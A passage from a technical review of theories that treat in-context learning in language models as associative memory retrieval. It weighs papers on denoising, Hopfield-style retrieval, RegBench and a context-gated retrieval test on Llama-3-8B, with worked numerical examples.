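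Recall can also be one stage in a longer process. *Revisiting In context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that a model summarises each example, merges the summary with the example's label, and then retrieves labels whose summaries resemble the query's. Kawata and Suzuki likewise treat recall as the step before a prediction. Both accounts keep the usual meaning of "recall" because they use it for only part of the computation. Recall does not explain how the model makes the summaries or the prediction.

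*In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* moves further away from associative recall, because the best answer is usually a weighted average of the stored examples. Suppose the clean value is equally likely to be $-1$ or $+1$, the noise has a variance of 1, and the observed value is 0.5. The probability that the clean value was $+1$ is then 0.73. Returning the nearer memory, $+1$, has an expected squared error of 1.08, while the weighted average, 0.46, has an expected squared error of 0.79 even though it was never stored. The theory remains informative, because it predicts both the weights and the number of steps.

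The idea that worked examples act as retrieval cues goes back at least to *In-Context Exemplars as Clues to Retrieving from Large Associative Memory* (2023). Wu, Hsiao and colleagues (2025) developed it for one-layer attention in *In-Context Learning as Conditioned Associative Memory Retrieval*. They argue that the examples reshape the energy landscape of a Hopfield-style memory, which changes what a query retrieves. They connect this to an existing theory in which a model averages the predictions of many possible rules, weighted by how plausible each is given the examples. For instance, if training had made doubling nine times as plausible as powers of two, the prediction for 3 would be $0.9\times6 + 0.1\times8 = 6.2$. Adding the example (4, 8) would rule out powers of two.

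This account covers linear regression, which simple lookup does not, but only by allowing the retrieved item to be a rule or a blend of rules. *In-Context Learning as Conditioned Associative Memory Retrieval* also reports that, in a simplified language model, examples helped more when they were accurate, similar to the test case and from a familiar setting. Almost any theory of learning from examples would predict this, so the result gives little support to recall in particular.

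A better test uses rules that were absent from training, because a model that only uses examples to select among rules it already knows should fail on new ones. Kapl and colleagues used the RegBench benchmark, in which each prompt contains strings from an artificial language and the test languages do not occur in training. Their grown and looped models predicted the new languages more accurately than an ordinary model did, and the advantage appeared within the first string. This is hard to describe as retrieving a known rule. But earlier work on RegBench linked success to attention heads that find earlier occurrences of the last few symbols and use what followed them, so a broader form of induction may explain much of the models' success.

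### Context as a gate

Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, tested a related theory on a pretrained language model. In their memory, the context gives some stored items a head start before the query is compared with them. The score of item $\mu$, with stored pattern $\zeta^{\mu}$, is

$$r_\mu = \zeta^{\mu}\cdot q + \lambda s_\mu,$$

where $s_\mu$ is the support from the context and $\lambda$ its strength. With $N$ items, the correct one gets a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$ if its score exceeds every other by

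$$\Delta \geq \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{(1-\epsilon)(N-1)}{\epsilon}.$$

With 1,000 items and $\beta = 1$, a lead of 6 from the query guarantees a probability of only 29 per cent. If the context adds 3.1 to that lead, the guaranteed probability rises to 90 per cent.

The test used Llama-3-8B and film reviews labelled positive or negative. The stored items were the vectors that the model uses to score every possible next token. The query was the model's internal state when it read a review without examples. The context was the change that examples made to that state, averaged over many reviews. Adding this average change to the state without examples gave about 86 per cent accuracy, compared with about 95 per cent when the model received the examples normally. The 86 per cent was the best result from many combinations of layers and strengths.

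The added vector is the same for every review, so it carries no information about whether a particular review is positive. That information must already be in the state without examples. The vector can only make some answers more likely than others, such as the two labels over the rest of the vocabulary, which is close to what a function vector does. The test also left out competition between similar memories and feedback from retrieval to the gate, which distinguish the theory from simply adding a vector. The test therefore supports the earlier work on function vectors at least as much as it supports the new memory model.

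This definition of "recall" is so broad that it covers every prediction a standard language model makes, because the model always compares its final state with a vector for each token. Even the answer to a sum that the model has just worked out counts as a retrieval. The claim that one shared vector can replace the examples is more informative because it can be tested, and the vector fell about nine points short. Averaging over reviews discards anything specific to a particular review, such as its resemblance to one of the examples, so the shortfall may come partly from losing the matching that induction heads do.
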